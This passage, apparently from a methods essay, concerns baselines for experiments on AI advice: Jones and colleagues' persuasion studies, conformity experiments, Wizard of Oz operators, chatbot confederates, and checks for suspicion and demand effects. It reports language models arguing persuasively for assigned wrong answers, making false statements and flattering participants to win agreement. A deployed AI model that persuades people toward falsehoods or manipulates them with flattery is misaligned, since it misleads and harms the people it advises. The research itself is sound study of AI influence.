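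In Experiment 1, the advisor was the language model GPT-4.5, and 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 was the same, but its 128 students got no feedback. The fifth question was one that the student was very unsure about. The share of students who switched on this question was:

| Advisor's record on the first four questions | Experiment 1 (feedback) | Experiment 2 (no feedback) |
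|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Jones and colleagues compared these rates with the chance baseline described earlier, (1 − c)/2, which was about 40% in Experiment 1. The formula assumes that a student with confidence c keeps their answer with probability c and otherwise picks again at random.

In the always-wrong group, 61% followed the advisor. If 40% would have switched anyway, the advisor changed the answers of (61 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 35% of those who would otherwise have kept them. The same calculation gives 67% for the half-right advisor and 92% for the always-right one. With about 40 students per group, only the difference in switch rates between the always-right and always-wrong advisors was statistically clear.

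#### Was it reasonable to follow the always-wrong advisor?

These students were close to guessing, so following an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row could be reasonable rather than deferential. Suppose a student expected the AI to be right 80% of the time and gave this belief the weight of 10 earlier trials. By the Bayesian formula given earlier, four errors should reduce the expected accuracy to 8/14, or 57%. Students' own answers to the fifth question were right 51% of the time, so switching to the AI's answer would still make sense. If the belief had the weight of only five earlier trials, the expected accuracy would fall to 4/9, or 44%, and the student should keep their own answer.

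The students in Experiment 2 had no direct way to see an advisor fail, so the experiment doesn't show that people keep trusting an advisor after seeing it fail. Every advisor agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two. The always-right advisor disagreed where the student was wrong, and the always-wrong advisor disagreed where the student was right. Since the students were confident about all four answers, they would have had to judge the arguments to tell the two advisors apart.

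The students did notice some difference between the advisors. On a seven-point scale of how often the advisor was wrong, they rated the always-right advisor 3.0 on average and the other two 4.0, but the difference had no detectable effect on whether they switched. The experiment gives good reason to worry about users who never learn whether advice was right, although their behaviour may be reasonable given what they know.

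#### Advisors that are right half the time

An advisor that is right half the time on two-option questions gives no information by its choice of answer, but its arguments may still be informative. Suppose a student can find an error in 40% of arguments for wrong answers but in only 10% of arguments for right ones. The student is then 1.5 times as likely (0.9/0.6) to find no error when the answer is right as when it is wrong. A student who was 50% confident in the advisor's answer should therefore become 60% confident after finding no error.

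Jones and colleagues' transcripts contained clues of this kind. The models made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for wrong answers and in 7% of those in which they argued for right ones. They also used mathematics more often when arguing for right answers.

Participants' ability to use these clues seems to have depended on how confident they were. When Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments, their model implied that the AI was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when it argued for the truth if people were 50% confident in their first answer, but about 17 points more persuasive if they were 90% confident. This may be partly because people who are confident and right know enough to spot a bad argument. For unsure participants, an advisor that was right half the time was nearly a null advisor, even though it gave reasons.

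Four questions are also too few for people to learn that an advisor is useless. An advisor that flips coins will get exactly two of four questions right 38% of the time, and one that is 80% accurate will do so 15% of the time. A participant who expected a good advisor and saw it get two right would have only weak evidence against that expectation.

### A bare answer against a full conversation

In Experiment 3, the factorial experiment described earlier, Jones and colleagues measured how much a conversation adds to a one-line hint that gives only the AI's answer. About half of the 420 students got feedback.

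On the fifth question, the advisor always argued against a correct answer that students were very sure of, so the chance baseline was only about 3%. Overall, 42% of students switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint:

| Feedback | Advisor's record | Conversation | Hint | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% | 42 |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% | 15 |
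| No | Always right | 38% | 19% | 19 |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% | 32 |

Subtracting the hint's effect removes the influence of seeing an AI's recommendation, along with any switching by chance. The remainder is the effect of everything else in the conversation, including the AI's arguments, its replies to objections, its friendliness and the extra time students spent thinking about the question. With about 50 students in each group, any one of these differences could easily be off by 15 points.

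The subtraction also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of conversation, because the instructions attributed the hint to "an experimental AI assistant" but called the source in conversations "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made students more cautious about the hint, which would exaggerate the effect of conversation. Using the same description for both would avoid this.

A third group that read a fixed paragraph with the model's best argument would show how much of the remaining effect came from reasons alone. Friendliness may also contribute. Across the four experiments, models that flattered participants were more likely to persuade them, even when the flattery came in the first message. But the experiments did not randomize flattery, so the models may have flattered people who were already easier to persuade.

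#### Which switches were unjustified?

All the students who switched in Experiment 3 ended up with a wrong answer, but some had good reason to switch. Students who got feedback had just learned that two of their four confident answers were wrong. If their advisor had been right on all four, it had the better record, so following it on the fifth question was reasonable. Many of the switches behind the highest rate in the table, 67%, may therefore have been justified.

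Switching is easiest to attribute to deference among students who knew that their advisor had been wrong every time. These students had a better record than the advisor, and if they expected it to keep being wrong, its disagreement was evidence that their own answer was right. Yet 21% switched after a conversation, compared with 6% after a hint. Neither rate was significantly above the chance baseline, so this comparison needs a much larger sample.

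#### When reasons add nothing

Conversation and reasons don't always make advice much more influential. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five other people. When ChatGPT argued in favour, 70% said it was right, compared with 27% when it argued against. When ChatGPT recommended pushing the stranger without giving a reason, 77% said it was right. Results didn't differ detectably between advice with and without an argument, or between ChatGPT and a "moral advisor".

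This may be because people already know the main arguments in this dilemma, so hearing them again adds little. The answer to an unfamiliar physics question is harder to accept without an explanation. If so, the effect of a bare assertion on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The moral experiment also shows that a bare recommendation can have a large effect, so a comparison that subtracts this effect may hide most of an advisor's influence.

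### Human advisors with the same instructions

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared the language model GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants in the study. Both had to argue for an assigned answer, and the 263 people they advised got feedback after every question. Across all five questions, people finished with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. These rates include questions on which the advisor already agreed with them at the start.

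A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. On the final question, where advisors always disagreed, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisors were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is odd if people simply learn how often an advisor is right, since the human advisors had the same records. Jones and colleagues suggest that the humans undermined their good records by explaining their answers badly. The humans made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a right answer, compared with about 5% for the AI, so they might have been more persuasive if they had given their answers without explanations.

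Some of the AI's lead came from human advisors not following instructions. They didn't properly argue for their assigned answer in 9.1% of conversations, while the models didn't in 3.5% of conversations across all four experiments. Participants also weren't assigned to a human or AI advisor completely at random, because those who couldn't find a human partner within three minutes got the AI instead. The lead remained when Jones and colleagues excluded these people.

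The experiment shows that GPT-5 was better than untrained people at winning agreement for answers it was told to defend, but not that AI advice changes behaviour more when advisors choose what to recommend. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the donation study described earlier, human and AI advisors recommended almost identical amounts, about £36 and £37 on average. So even if participants had trusted one kind of advisor much more, their average donations might have been similar. Assigning both kinds of advisor the same mix of high and low amounts would better test which has more influence.

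### Wrong answers and the option to say "I don't know"

Most advice experiments require an answer to every question, so they can't show whether advice makes people answer when they should say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

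Participants who could ask the live model for help declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% in a group without AI. When recorded wrong answers replaced the live model, the rates were 3% and 44%.

The later experiments also varied whether accuracy affected participants' pay. With incentives, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. In Studies 2 and 3, participants could ask for the AI's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically:

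| Study | Incentive | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI was available, incentives made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately. But people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it. In Study 3, participants with incentives got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong without AI, an estimated loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. With AI, they got 16% right and 76% wrong, an estimated loss of about 36 cents.

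Study 2 also asked participants how confident they were after each answer. When there was no incentive, average confidence rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it, even though accuracy fell. The group without AI declined less in this study than in the others, possibly because the confidence rating discouraged declining, so the researchers removed the rating from Study 3. A study that measures both confidence and declining could ask for confidence in only some of the groups.

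The researchers argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. That is true if we judge delegation by the AI's actual accuracy, but participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong, and they weren't told which model it was. Other models the researchers tested, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect a right answer.

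The effect of incentives is better evidence that people relied on the AI too much. The advice was equally bad with and without incentives, yet people who had money at stake used it less and did better. This suggests that some of the others accepted answers they would have questioned if they had cared more about being right. But the experiments can't show that the AI label was responsible, because no group saw the same wrong answers attributed to another source. Researchers could test this by presenting the recorded answers to another group as guesses by earlier participants.

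## Using hidden operators and accomplices

A hidden person can respond to whatever a participant says while following the researcher's rules, whereas a fixed script can't answer an objection and a live language model may answer it in a way the researcher didn't plan. Psychologists have long used such people as confederates, and computer scientists use them as operators in Wizard of Oz studies.

### Confederates in conformity research

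Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955) describes experiments in which one real participant sat among several confederates and said which of three lines matched another in length. On 12 critical trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. Participants also gave that answer on 36.8% of those trials, according to Knowt's notes on Asch's 1956 monograph, *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. Macmillan's textbook page *Asch's Conformity Experiment* reports that 76% of participants conformed at least once. The lines were easy to judge, as 35 of 37 people who judged them alone made no errors, according to allaboutpsychology's *Would You Go Along With The Crowd*.

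These errors may not all be deference, even though participants could see the right answer. The confederates appeared to be judging the same lines, and participants had no reason to think their own eyesight was better. Suppose everyone is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and there are only two options. If one other person disagrees with the participant, the participant is as likely to be wrong as right. If two others disagree with the participant, the odds are 99 to 1 that the participant is wrong.

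This calculation overstates how reasonable it was to conform, because the confederates heard one another's answers and might have been copying, and because an obvious mistake by a whole group suggests a trick. Still, Asch's error rates reflect both deference and reasonable trust in people who seemed competent.

Live confederates also take a lot of labor. Asch needed a group of them to test a single person, and they had to act convincingly every time. Richard Crutchfield replaced them with signal lights. The encyclopaedia article *Crutchfield situation* describes five participants who sat in separate cubicles and answered by flipping switches. The experimenter told them that each person's answers would appear as lights on the others' panels. In fact, the experimenter controlled the lights, and all five people were real participants.

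*Conformity and character* (Crutchfield, 1955) examined what kind of person conforms, drawing on a three-day assessment of a hundred men at a personality research institute. Lights showed the men answers supposedly given by others, so differences between the men couldn't come from one confederate acting better than another. Deutsch and Gerard used lights in a similar way. But lights also remove faces, voices and the discomfort of contradicting people aloud, so these experiments measured a narrower kind of influence than Asch's did. Online studies that show participants invented answers from "other people" have the same limitation.

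### Wizard of Oz studies in computing

In computing, the hidden person originally stood in for software that nobody had built yet. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) traces the approach to work on airline ticket machines in the 1970s, when some researchers called it "experimenter in the loop". The name "Wizard of Oz" appeared in 1982 and comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which the wizard turns out to be a man working a machine behind a curtain.

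J. F. Kelley developed the method in the early 1980s to design office software that could understand ordinary English. *On LLM Wizards* (Fang, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) summarises the two phases of Kelley's work. At first, the experimenter simulated the whole system. Later, real language-processing software did part of the work and the experimenter helped it.

Designers like Kelley wanted to learn what people would say to a machine so that they could build one that understood them. Researchers who study influence want to know how people respond to what the machine tells them, so improvisation by the operator is a much bigger problem for them. If an operator invents a helpful reply, a designer gains a useful idea, but in an influence study one participant has received different advice from the rest.

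### Running a Wizard of Oz study

The researcher must first decide which parts of the machine a person will simulate. An operator can interpret what participants say, choose the recommendation, write the reply, or do all three. Porcheron and colleagues cite a review that identified 16 variations.

In an advice experiment, software should choose the recommendation, and the operator shouldn't know the right answer. An operator who knows it may unintentionally defend good advice more convincingly than bad advice, which would give participants clues about the right answer even when the recommendations are random. If the operator also picks from prepared replies, they contribute only their understanding of what the participant said.

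The researcher then writes down what the operator may do. For the forecaster who sees an AI figure of 160, the rules might be:

| What the participant does | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Asks for a recommendation | Sends the figure that the software assigned |
| Asks for a reason | Sends the one prepared reason for that question |
| Raises an objection | Sends the prepared reply to that objection, or a general reply if none fits |
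| Asks how accurate the advisor is | Repeats the description in the instructions |
| Changes the subject | Sends a prepared sentence that returns to the forecast |

Operators still have to interpret these rules. Porcheron and colleagues filmed themselves running a study in which 21 people gave spoken instructions to a robot vacuum cleaner in a chemistry laboratory. One researcher explained the tasks. Another sat in the room pretending to observe, but secretly used a laptop to make the robot talk and a tablet to make it move.

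The researchers had decided that if someone asked the robot to clean without naming a place, it should ask where. But when one participant said they were going to direct it to a new area to clean, the operator made it reply that it didn't understand. Seconds later, the participant mentioned "another area to clean", and the operator sent the planned question. This inconsistency did little harm in a study of how people phrase commands, but in an influence study it could make the advisor seem competent to one participant and incompetent to another.

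Operators need to practise on difficult cases. Researchers can test them by showing several operators the same messages from pilot participants and counting how often they choose the same reply. The agreement has to be very high. If two operators agree on 90% of messages and their disagreements are independent, they will choose identical replies throughout a ten-message conversation only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

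#### Delays, mistakes and departures from the rules

The advisor's delays and mistakes should resemble those of a plausible machine. In one exchange that Porcheron and colleagues transcribed, the robot answered 4.3 seconds after the participant stopped speaking. During that time, the operator selected a prepared sentence, typed the missing word "forward" and started the robot. That may have been acceptable for a robot in 2019, but users of current voice assistants would probably find it slow. Researchers can time a real system and have software delay each reply by at least as long. This prevents suspiciously fast replies but doesn't speed up a slow operator.

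If the machine is supposed to misunderstand people occasionally, software should set the timing. Operators who choose for themselves might fake misunderstandings more often with rude or unclear participants, and the researcher might then conclude that such people are harder to influence.

Researchers also need a record of every departure from the rules. Porcheron and colleagues had not planned to accept "move" as a command, but decided on the spot to allow it when a participant used it. They wrote such decisions on sticky notes and later copied them into a document, so that they could treat later participants consistently. This is sensible when designing a product, but in an experiment it means that early and late participants meet slightly different advisors. It's better to settle the rules in pilot sessions and then freeze them, and to spread the conditions evenly over the study in case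 the operators' behaviour changes anyway.

Some departures from the script are hard to see in a log of the machine's messages. In one study, when the robot got stuck, the researcher beside the participant remarked aloud that it seemed to be having a problem. The operator took the hint and made the robot say "I have a problem". Later, the researcher said they were going to give the robot an instruction, which signaled the operator to get ready. To the participant, these remarks sounded like ordinary conversation. In an advice study, a researcher in the room could just as easily pass on hints about the participant or the right answer, so it is safer to keep researchers out of the room or to record the room as well.

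Published papers often leave out details about their hidden operators. Laurel Riek's 2012 review of Wizard of Oz studies with robots found that few reported training the operators or measuring the operators' mistakes, and it proposed reporting guidelines. Without these details, readers can't tell whether two conditions differed only in the way the researchers intended.

Finally, researchers need to find out whether participants believed the advisor was a machine. *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* (2023), an anonymous workshop paper, suggests asking them afterwards how far the advisor was autonomous or controlled by a human. It also suggests a stricter test, in which researchers tell participants that they will meet a human in one block of the study and an AI in the other, without saying which comes first. The same operator plays both. If participants rate the supposed AI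 as no more autonomous than the supposed human, the operator isn't convincing as a machine.

### A simulated AI teammate

*Vero* (Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) simulated an AI teammate on Zoom. Operators covered their cameras and appeared as an animated figure called Vero, which could idle, listen, speak, ask for a turn and wave. Teams of two or three people worked with Vero on creative and problem-solving tasks, such as ranking 15 objects by how useful they would be for surviving on the Moon.

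The operators spoke in their own voices. The researchers had tried altered and computer-generated voices, but operators found these hard to use and conversations felt slow and unnatural, as Hohenstein, Larson and colleagues (2022) report in an earlier paper also called *Vero*. So the researchers made a video to prepare participants for a machine that sounded human. They included a clip of Google's Duplex assistant booking a haircut by phone, and said Vero had several voices and accents. They also claimed the project was classified, to explain why nobody had heard of it.

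Operators had a script of approved statements, along with phrases for questions the script didn't cover, such as saying that something wasn't in Vero's database. Afterwards, 154 of the 168 participants (92%) said Vero was most likely a technology, and the other 14 said it was a human. Participants' attitudes to robots and new technology, measured beforehand, had no detectable relation to their answers.

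The method clearly fooled most people, although a single question can't separate firm believers from those repeating what they had been told in the video. Participants' explanations suggest why it worked. About a quarter compared Vero to technology they already knew, such as Siri or Google. Another 19% mentioned its limited knowledge or abilities, and 16% mentioned generic, canned or incorrect answers.

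The operators were convincing partly because the script made them seem worse at conversation than they were. This is a problem for using the method to study persuasion by current AI. People who use chatbots every day expect fluent answers on almost any subject, so they might now be suspicious of a machine that keeps replying that something isn't in its database. Even if they believed they were talking to an AI, they would be judging an unusually poor one.

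The evidence that operators behaved consistently is weaker. Schecter and colleagues compared the average length of the 23 operators' utterances and found no significant differences within any of their three conditions. But they had only about two observations per operator in each condition, so they could easily have missed real differences. Operators could also have given different advice in utterances of the same length.

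Participants didn't treat Vero entirely like a colleague. Operators most often reported that people were polite (35% of reports), but they described being ignored in 17.5% of reports and rudeness or other bad treatment in 15%. Researchers should prepare operators for this, both for the operators' own sake (some may also dislike deceiving people) and because an irritated operator may argue differently from a calm one.

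### Language models as operators and confederates

A language model can now do most of what Kelley's operators did. It can stand in for a more specialised chatbot that a company is considering building, or act as a confederate whose personality and goals the researcher chooses. The researcher loses some control over the exact wording but can run many more conversations.

Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as an operator in two stages. They first had it hold 131 conversations with another copy of GPT-4 playing the participant, so that no real person would see harmful messages. The operator's messages were almost never toxic, but they became more repetitive as the conversations went on. The similarity between its successive messages, on a scale where 1 is identical meaning, rose from 0.53 in the first third of a conversation to 0.66 in the last. A setting that varied the model's word choices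 more reduced the repetition, but made the messages hard to read at its highest value.

Fang and colleagues then recruited 56 people to talk to "Jamie", a GPT-4 operator that hid its identity and tried to persuade them to get an electric car. In a matched sample of conversations, Jamie repeated itself less with people than with the simulated participants (0.48 against 0.57). Simulated participants are therefore useful for finding faults but poor for estimating how often the faults will occur with real people.

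Participants rated the conversation and their partner at about 4.4 out of 5. But two experts who read the transcripts found that Jamie acted too much like a salesperson when participants were reluctant, and wrongly assumed that participants could charge a car at home or had no money worries. High ratings from participants are thus a poor check on whether a model is playing its role properly. Many participants recognised Jamie as a bot because it typed faster than a person could.

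#### Keeping a model in its role

More recent tools make it easier to put such models into ordinary surveys. *Generative AI as a Research Confederate* (Garvey and Blanchard, 2025) presents LUCID ("LLM-Unified Confederate for Interactive Dialogue"), a toolkit that lets researchers set a chatbot's behaviour, randomly assign participants to conditions and save complete transcripts.

In *New Tools, New Rules*, Blanchard, Duani and colleagues (2025) used LUCID to have a GPT-powered chatbot interview 503 people about buying fruit and vegetables. They instructed it to collect exactly eight replies and to ask about oddly shaped produce around the middle of the interview. They warn that such instructions are more like strong suggestions than rules. When they entered the same opening message in two separate surveys, the model asked a different follow-up question each time, and small differences like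 this can make two conversations diverge.

To keep the model on task, researchers can add a hidden reminder to each message a participant sends. If someone starts talking about electronics, for instance, the model also receives an instruction to stick to produce. Blanchard and colleagues also recommend recording the model version, its settings, all instructions and the rules for excluding failed conversations. Researchers should also test whether participants noticed the intended behaviour, since a model told to be assertive may not come across that way.

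A model can play a social role without pretending to be human. *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research* (Becker, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool, ResearchChatAI, and reports three studies that used it with 789 people. In one of them, participants wrote a social media post with help from "AI leader Charlie". Becker and colleagues instructed Charlie either to use nine techniques of charismatic leadership, such as metaphors and contrasts, or to stay neutral and structured. They kept the neutral version positive and rational to avoid comparing a good leader with a bad one.

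Charlie also rated the posts, and the rating determined a bonus of up to $0.50. This gave Charlie real authority, which is difficult to create by asking people to imagine a manager. But a participant who took Charlie's advice may simply have wanted the bonus. To measure deference with this design, researchers would need another group whose pay didn't depend on the advisor's opinion.

### Choosing between a person, a script and a model

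The three methods fail in different ways:

| | Human operator | Fixed script | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Rules limit the replies, but operators interpret them differently | The researcher chooses every word | Instructions shape the replies but don't fix them |
| Realism | Can respond to anything, but slowly | Good for single statements, poor for conversations | Fast and fluent, which can reveal a model posing as a person |
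| Cost | Rises with every conversation | Mostly writing and testing the messages | Setting up and checking transcripts, plus a charge for use |
| Repeatability | Depends on similar people and training | Anyone can show the same messages | Replies vary, and the company may withdraw the model |

Human operators require considerable staff time. With one operator per participant, 400 conversations of 20 minutes take 133 hours, or 267 if a second researcher has to be in the room, as in the vacuum-cleaner study. Schecter and colleagues ran several Zoom rooms at once, which shortened data collection but did not reduce the total hours worked.

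Human operators don't necessarily follow instructions better than models. Jones and colleagues found that their untrained human advisors followed instructions less reliably than their models did. Trained operators would probably do better, but researchers shouldn't assume people are easier to control than a model when choosing between them.

Models can give different answers to identical requests, as they did when Choi and colleagues asked for pension portfolios, so saving a model's instructions isn't enough to reproduce a study. Saving the transcripts at least lets other researchers see what each participant read and replay those messages as a script.

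Researchers can also combine the methods by writing all the replies in advance and using a model only to choose the one that best fits what the participant said. The advisor would respond faster than a human operator and use only sentences the researchers had approved. The model would sometimes choose the wrong reply, but researchers could measure how often by running it on pilot messages, as they would with a person. This approach seems best for studies that need some conversation but not the full persuasive ability of a live model.

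### When is a hidden human a suitable baseline?

A hidden human is most useful for keeping participants' beliefs about the advisor the same while changing who writes the messages. Suppose a researcher returns to the proposed road charge and varies both the writer and the label. The average movements towards the advisor's side, again invented, are:

| | Participants think it's an AI | Participants think it's a human |
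|---|---|---|
| A model writes the messages | 12 | 14 |
| A person writes the messages | 8 | 9 |

Among people who thought they were talking to an AI, those who read the model's messages moved 4 points further than those who read a person's. Both groups saw the same label, so it can't explain the difference. Among people who read human-written messages, the AI label reduced movement by 1 point. If the researcher had compared only an openly labelled AI with an openly labelled human, the difference would have been 3 points, and the 4-point advantage of the model's messages couldn't have been separated from the 1-point penalty of the AI label.

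On its own, the figure of 8 measures human influence under an AI label. A researcher who ran only this group and reported the result as the influence of AI would underestimate the model's influence by a third. With a skilled operator and a weak model, the researcher would overestimate it. The figure is also weak evidence of deference, since the hidden operator may have given good reasons. A hidden operator is a null advisor only if they give random recommendations and add no informative arguments.

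The effect of the label is harder to interpret in a conversation than on a fixed text. People who think they are talking to a machine may ignore or insult it, as some did with Vero, which changes what the operator has to say. The 1-point penalty would include the effects of these changes in the conversation. Where possible, operators shouldn't know which label a participant has seen, because knowing may change how they behave. This is feasible if they only choose from prepared replies, but not if they have to act like a machine.

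Imitating a current model in real time is close to impossible without using one. At the pace of the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a person would need more than eight minutes to send a reply as long as the AI's average reply. An operator could keep up only by sending prepared text or text from a model, and participants would then mostly be responding to that text. The operator would also have to imitate the model's mistakes. *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* doubts that operators can do this, because a system's behavior is hard to predict before it is trained.

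That objection matters less when a study isn't about a particular model's behaviour. Hidden operators still suit studies of how people react when they believe they are dealing with a machine, and trials of robots with abilities that nobody has built. They also suit studies where a person must check each reply before the participant sees it, as with some medical advice. But to measure how much an existing chatbot influences people, researchers should test the chatbot itself and use a hidden human only for comparison.

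## Finding out whether the baseline worked

A baseline is only useful if participants experienced it the way the researcher intended. If they realized that a hidden person was operating the advisor, tried to help the researcher, or left because they were irritated, the difference between the baseline and the real advisor is hard to interpret. Researchers can detect most of these problems, but they usually have to plan the checks before collecting data.

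### Suspicion

Participants who suspect that an advisor is fake may ignore it, test it or play along, so their answers don't show how people treat a real one. Researchers can check for this by asking participants afterwards, first what they thought the study was about and finally whether they doubted the advisor. They should ask before revealing the truth. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told 64 people that an AI was adjusting the pace of a task, although no AI was running. They revealed that this was false before asking whether participants had believed it. Ten said no, 27 said partly and 27 said yes, but some of the doubters may have begun to doubt only after they were told.

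Telling participants what the advisor is doesn't settle what they believe. Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, had 29 people play the board game Connect 4 with advice from a robot that a hidden human controlled. The robot told some of them the truth, told others that it was autonomous, and told the rest nothing. Afterwards, they rated how autonomous they thought it was:

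| What the robot told them | Thought it was autonomous | Thought a human controlled it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human controls me | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| I am autonomous | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only 3 of the 11 people who heard the truth believed it. Researchers should therefore check beliefs in every group, including those they haven't deceived. Honest studies can also reduce suspicion by telling participants at the start that there is no deception, as *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* did.

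#### Should researchers exclude doubters?

Many researchers remove participants who didn't believe the cover story, arguing that these people never really received the treatment. Others object that this undoes random assignment, because the people who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable.

Suppose a chatbot tells one group of 200 people that it is an AI and another group of 200 that it is human. Each group contains 100 trusting people, who move 10 points whatever the label, and 100 sceptical people, who move 2. Both groups move 6 points on average, so the label has no effect. If the researcher removes 60 sceptics from the second group because they doubted that the chatbot was human, the remaining 140 move an average of (100 × 10 + 40 × 2) / 140 = 7.7 points. The human label now seems to add 1.7 points. The study of COVID-19 conspiracy theories described earlier may have this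 problem.

The objection seems arithmetically right to me, but keeping everyone also has a drawback, because doubters dilute any real effect of the label.

If the label affects only people who believe it, researchers can estimate its effect on them by dividing the difference between the full groups by the share of believers. For example, a difference of 4 points with 80% believers would imply an effect of 5 points.

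The main analysis should therefore include everyone, with results after exclusions reported as secondary. Excluding people for something they did before random assignment, such as failing a reading check, doesn't cause this bias. In Kloft and colleagues' experiment, the sham AI's effect on response times didn't vary with belief. This is mildly reassuring, although only ten people fully disbelieved.

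### Trying to please the researcher

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and help produce it. The resulting distortion, called a demand effect, is a particular concern in advice experiments because asking for a second answer hints that participants should change their first. Warning signs include participants who can state the hypothesis when asked, and effects that shrink when participants are paid for accuracy.

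de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed measuring the problem by deliberately making it worse. The researcher tells some participants that the study expects higher answers than normal, and tells others that it expects lower ones. If these messages are stronger than any hint in the ordinary study, and people tend to comply rather than defy, the answer they would give without any hint lies between the two averages.

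The same method gives limits for the difference between an advisor and a baseline. Let a₁ be the average movement with the advisor and a₀ the average with the baseline, with a plus or minus sign for the groups that the researcher pushed up or down. Then:

a₁⁻ − a₀⁺ ≤ true difference ≤ a₁⁺ − a₀⁻

In the invented road-charge study, people moved 12 points with the live model and 2 with an unrelated chat. Suppose the messages change the first figure to 13.5 or 11 and the second to 2.5 or 1.5. The true difference then lies between 11 − 2.5 = 8.5 and 13.5 − 1.5 = 12 points, so demand can't explain most of the effect.

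de Quidt and colleagues tried this on 11 standard economic tasks with about 19,000 participants. When they merely stated what they expected, the gap between the upper and lower limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations. When they told people "You will do us a favor" by choosing more or less than normal, it averaged 0.6. They also tried giving the treatment and control groups the same message, so that both had the same idea of what the researchers wanted. In a task that tested whether pay increases effort, this changed the estimated effect by less than 10%.

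Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the hypothesis. This didn't detectably change the results. Paying people to confirm the hypothesis changed the results only sometimes.

In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could use demand to reverse a finding. People typically overvalue a small chance of winning a prize and undervalue a large one. The researchers asked some students, as a favour, to give a lower value for a lottery worth $1 on average, and asked others to give a higher value for one worth $9. The students still overvalued the first by $0.74 and undervalued the second by $2.89. Strong requests didn't eliminate or reverse any of the directional effects they tested,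 among students or online participants. But in the larger online samples, the requests produced an apparent effect where there should have been none.

That exception matters for null advisors, because predicting that people ignore worthless advice also means predicting no effect. In the earlier example, the weights on random advice and on the same numbers from dice differed by 0.17 standard deviations, barely more than the average gap that de Quidt and colleagues produced just by stating an expectation. A study large enough to detect a difference this small should therefore also measure demand.

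There is less reason to worry when effects are larger. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that good design is normally enough. But most of this evidence comes from economic games and surveys, where the hint is weaker than in an advice experiment.

Some AI studies offer more direct evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people moved about half as far after reading that their chatbot had instructions to persuade them. If participants had mainly wanted to oblige, knowing which way the chatbot would push should have made them move further. (Some may have thought the researchers wanted them to resist.)

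Researchers can also check when an effect begins. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an AI sometimes withheld its advice, and the instructions described this favourably. If the instructions had created a demand effect, participants should have accepted more advice from the start. Before the AI first withheld advice, experts who had read the instructions accepted 3.9 percentage points more than the control group, which the paper treats as no difference. But the reported p-value of 0.784 implies a margin of error of roughly 28 points either way, so this test could have missed a large effect. Stronger evidence against a demand effect is that withholding advice reduced acceptance among people who thought they had little expertise, since the same favourable instructions should have increased acceptance for everyone.

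Asking participants for a first answer may increase demand effects by showing them that the study is about change. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that an influential recommendation to ask before and after whenever possible rests on six experiments with convenience samples. A researcher who is unsure can ask a random half of participants for a first answer and compare their final answers with everyone else's.

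### Different expectations

A baseline can match the real advisor in length and format and still lead people to expect something different. This matters because people who think an AI is helping them may feel they are doing better, or actually do better, even when there is no AI. Researchers call this the placebo effect of AI.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles and told some of them that an AI was adjusting the difficulty, but the difficulty never changed. In the second of two experiments, 75 people did the puzzles both with and without an AI that supposedly read their stress levels through a webcam. Participants expected to solve more puzzles with the AI and afterwards thought they had, but their scores were almost the same. People who expected more from the AI did improve slightly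 more with it, although this correlation doesn't show that their expectations caused the improvement.

Kloft and colleagues then tried to remove the effect with a negative description. Their participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told about half of them that the AI was unreliable, made people perform worse and increased their stress, but these people still expected to do better with it. Across both descriptions, participants responded about 7 milliseconds faster and slightly more accurately when they thought the AI was on. The description made no detectable difference to speed or accuracy.

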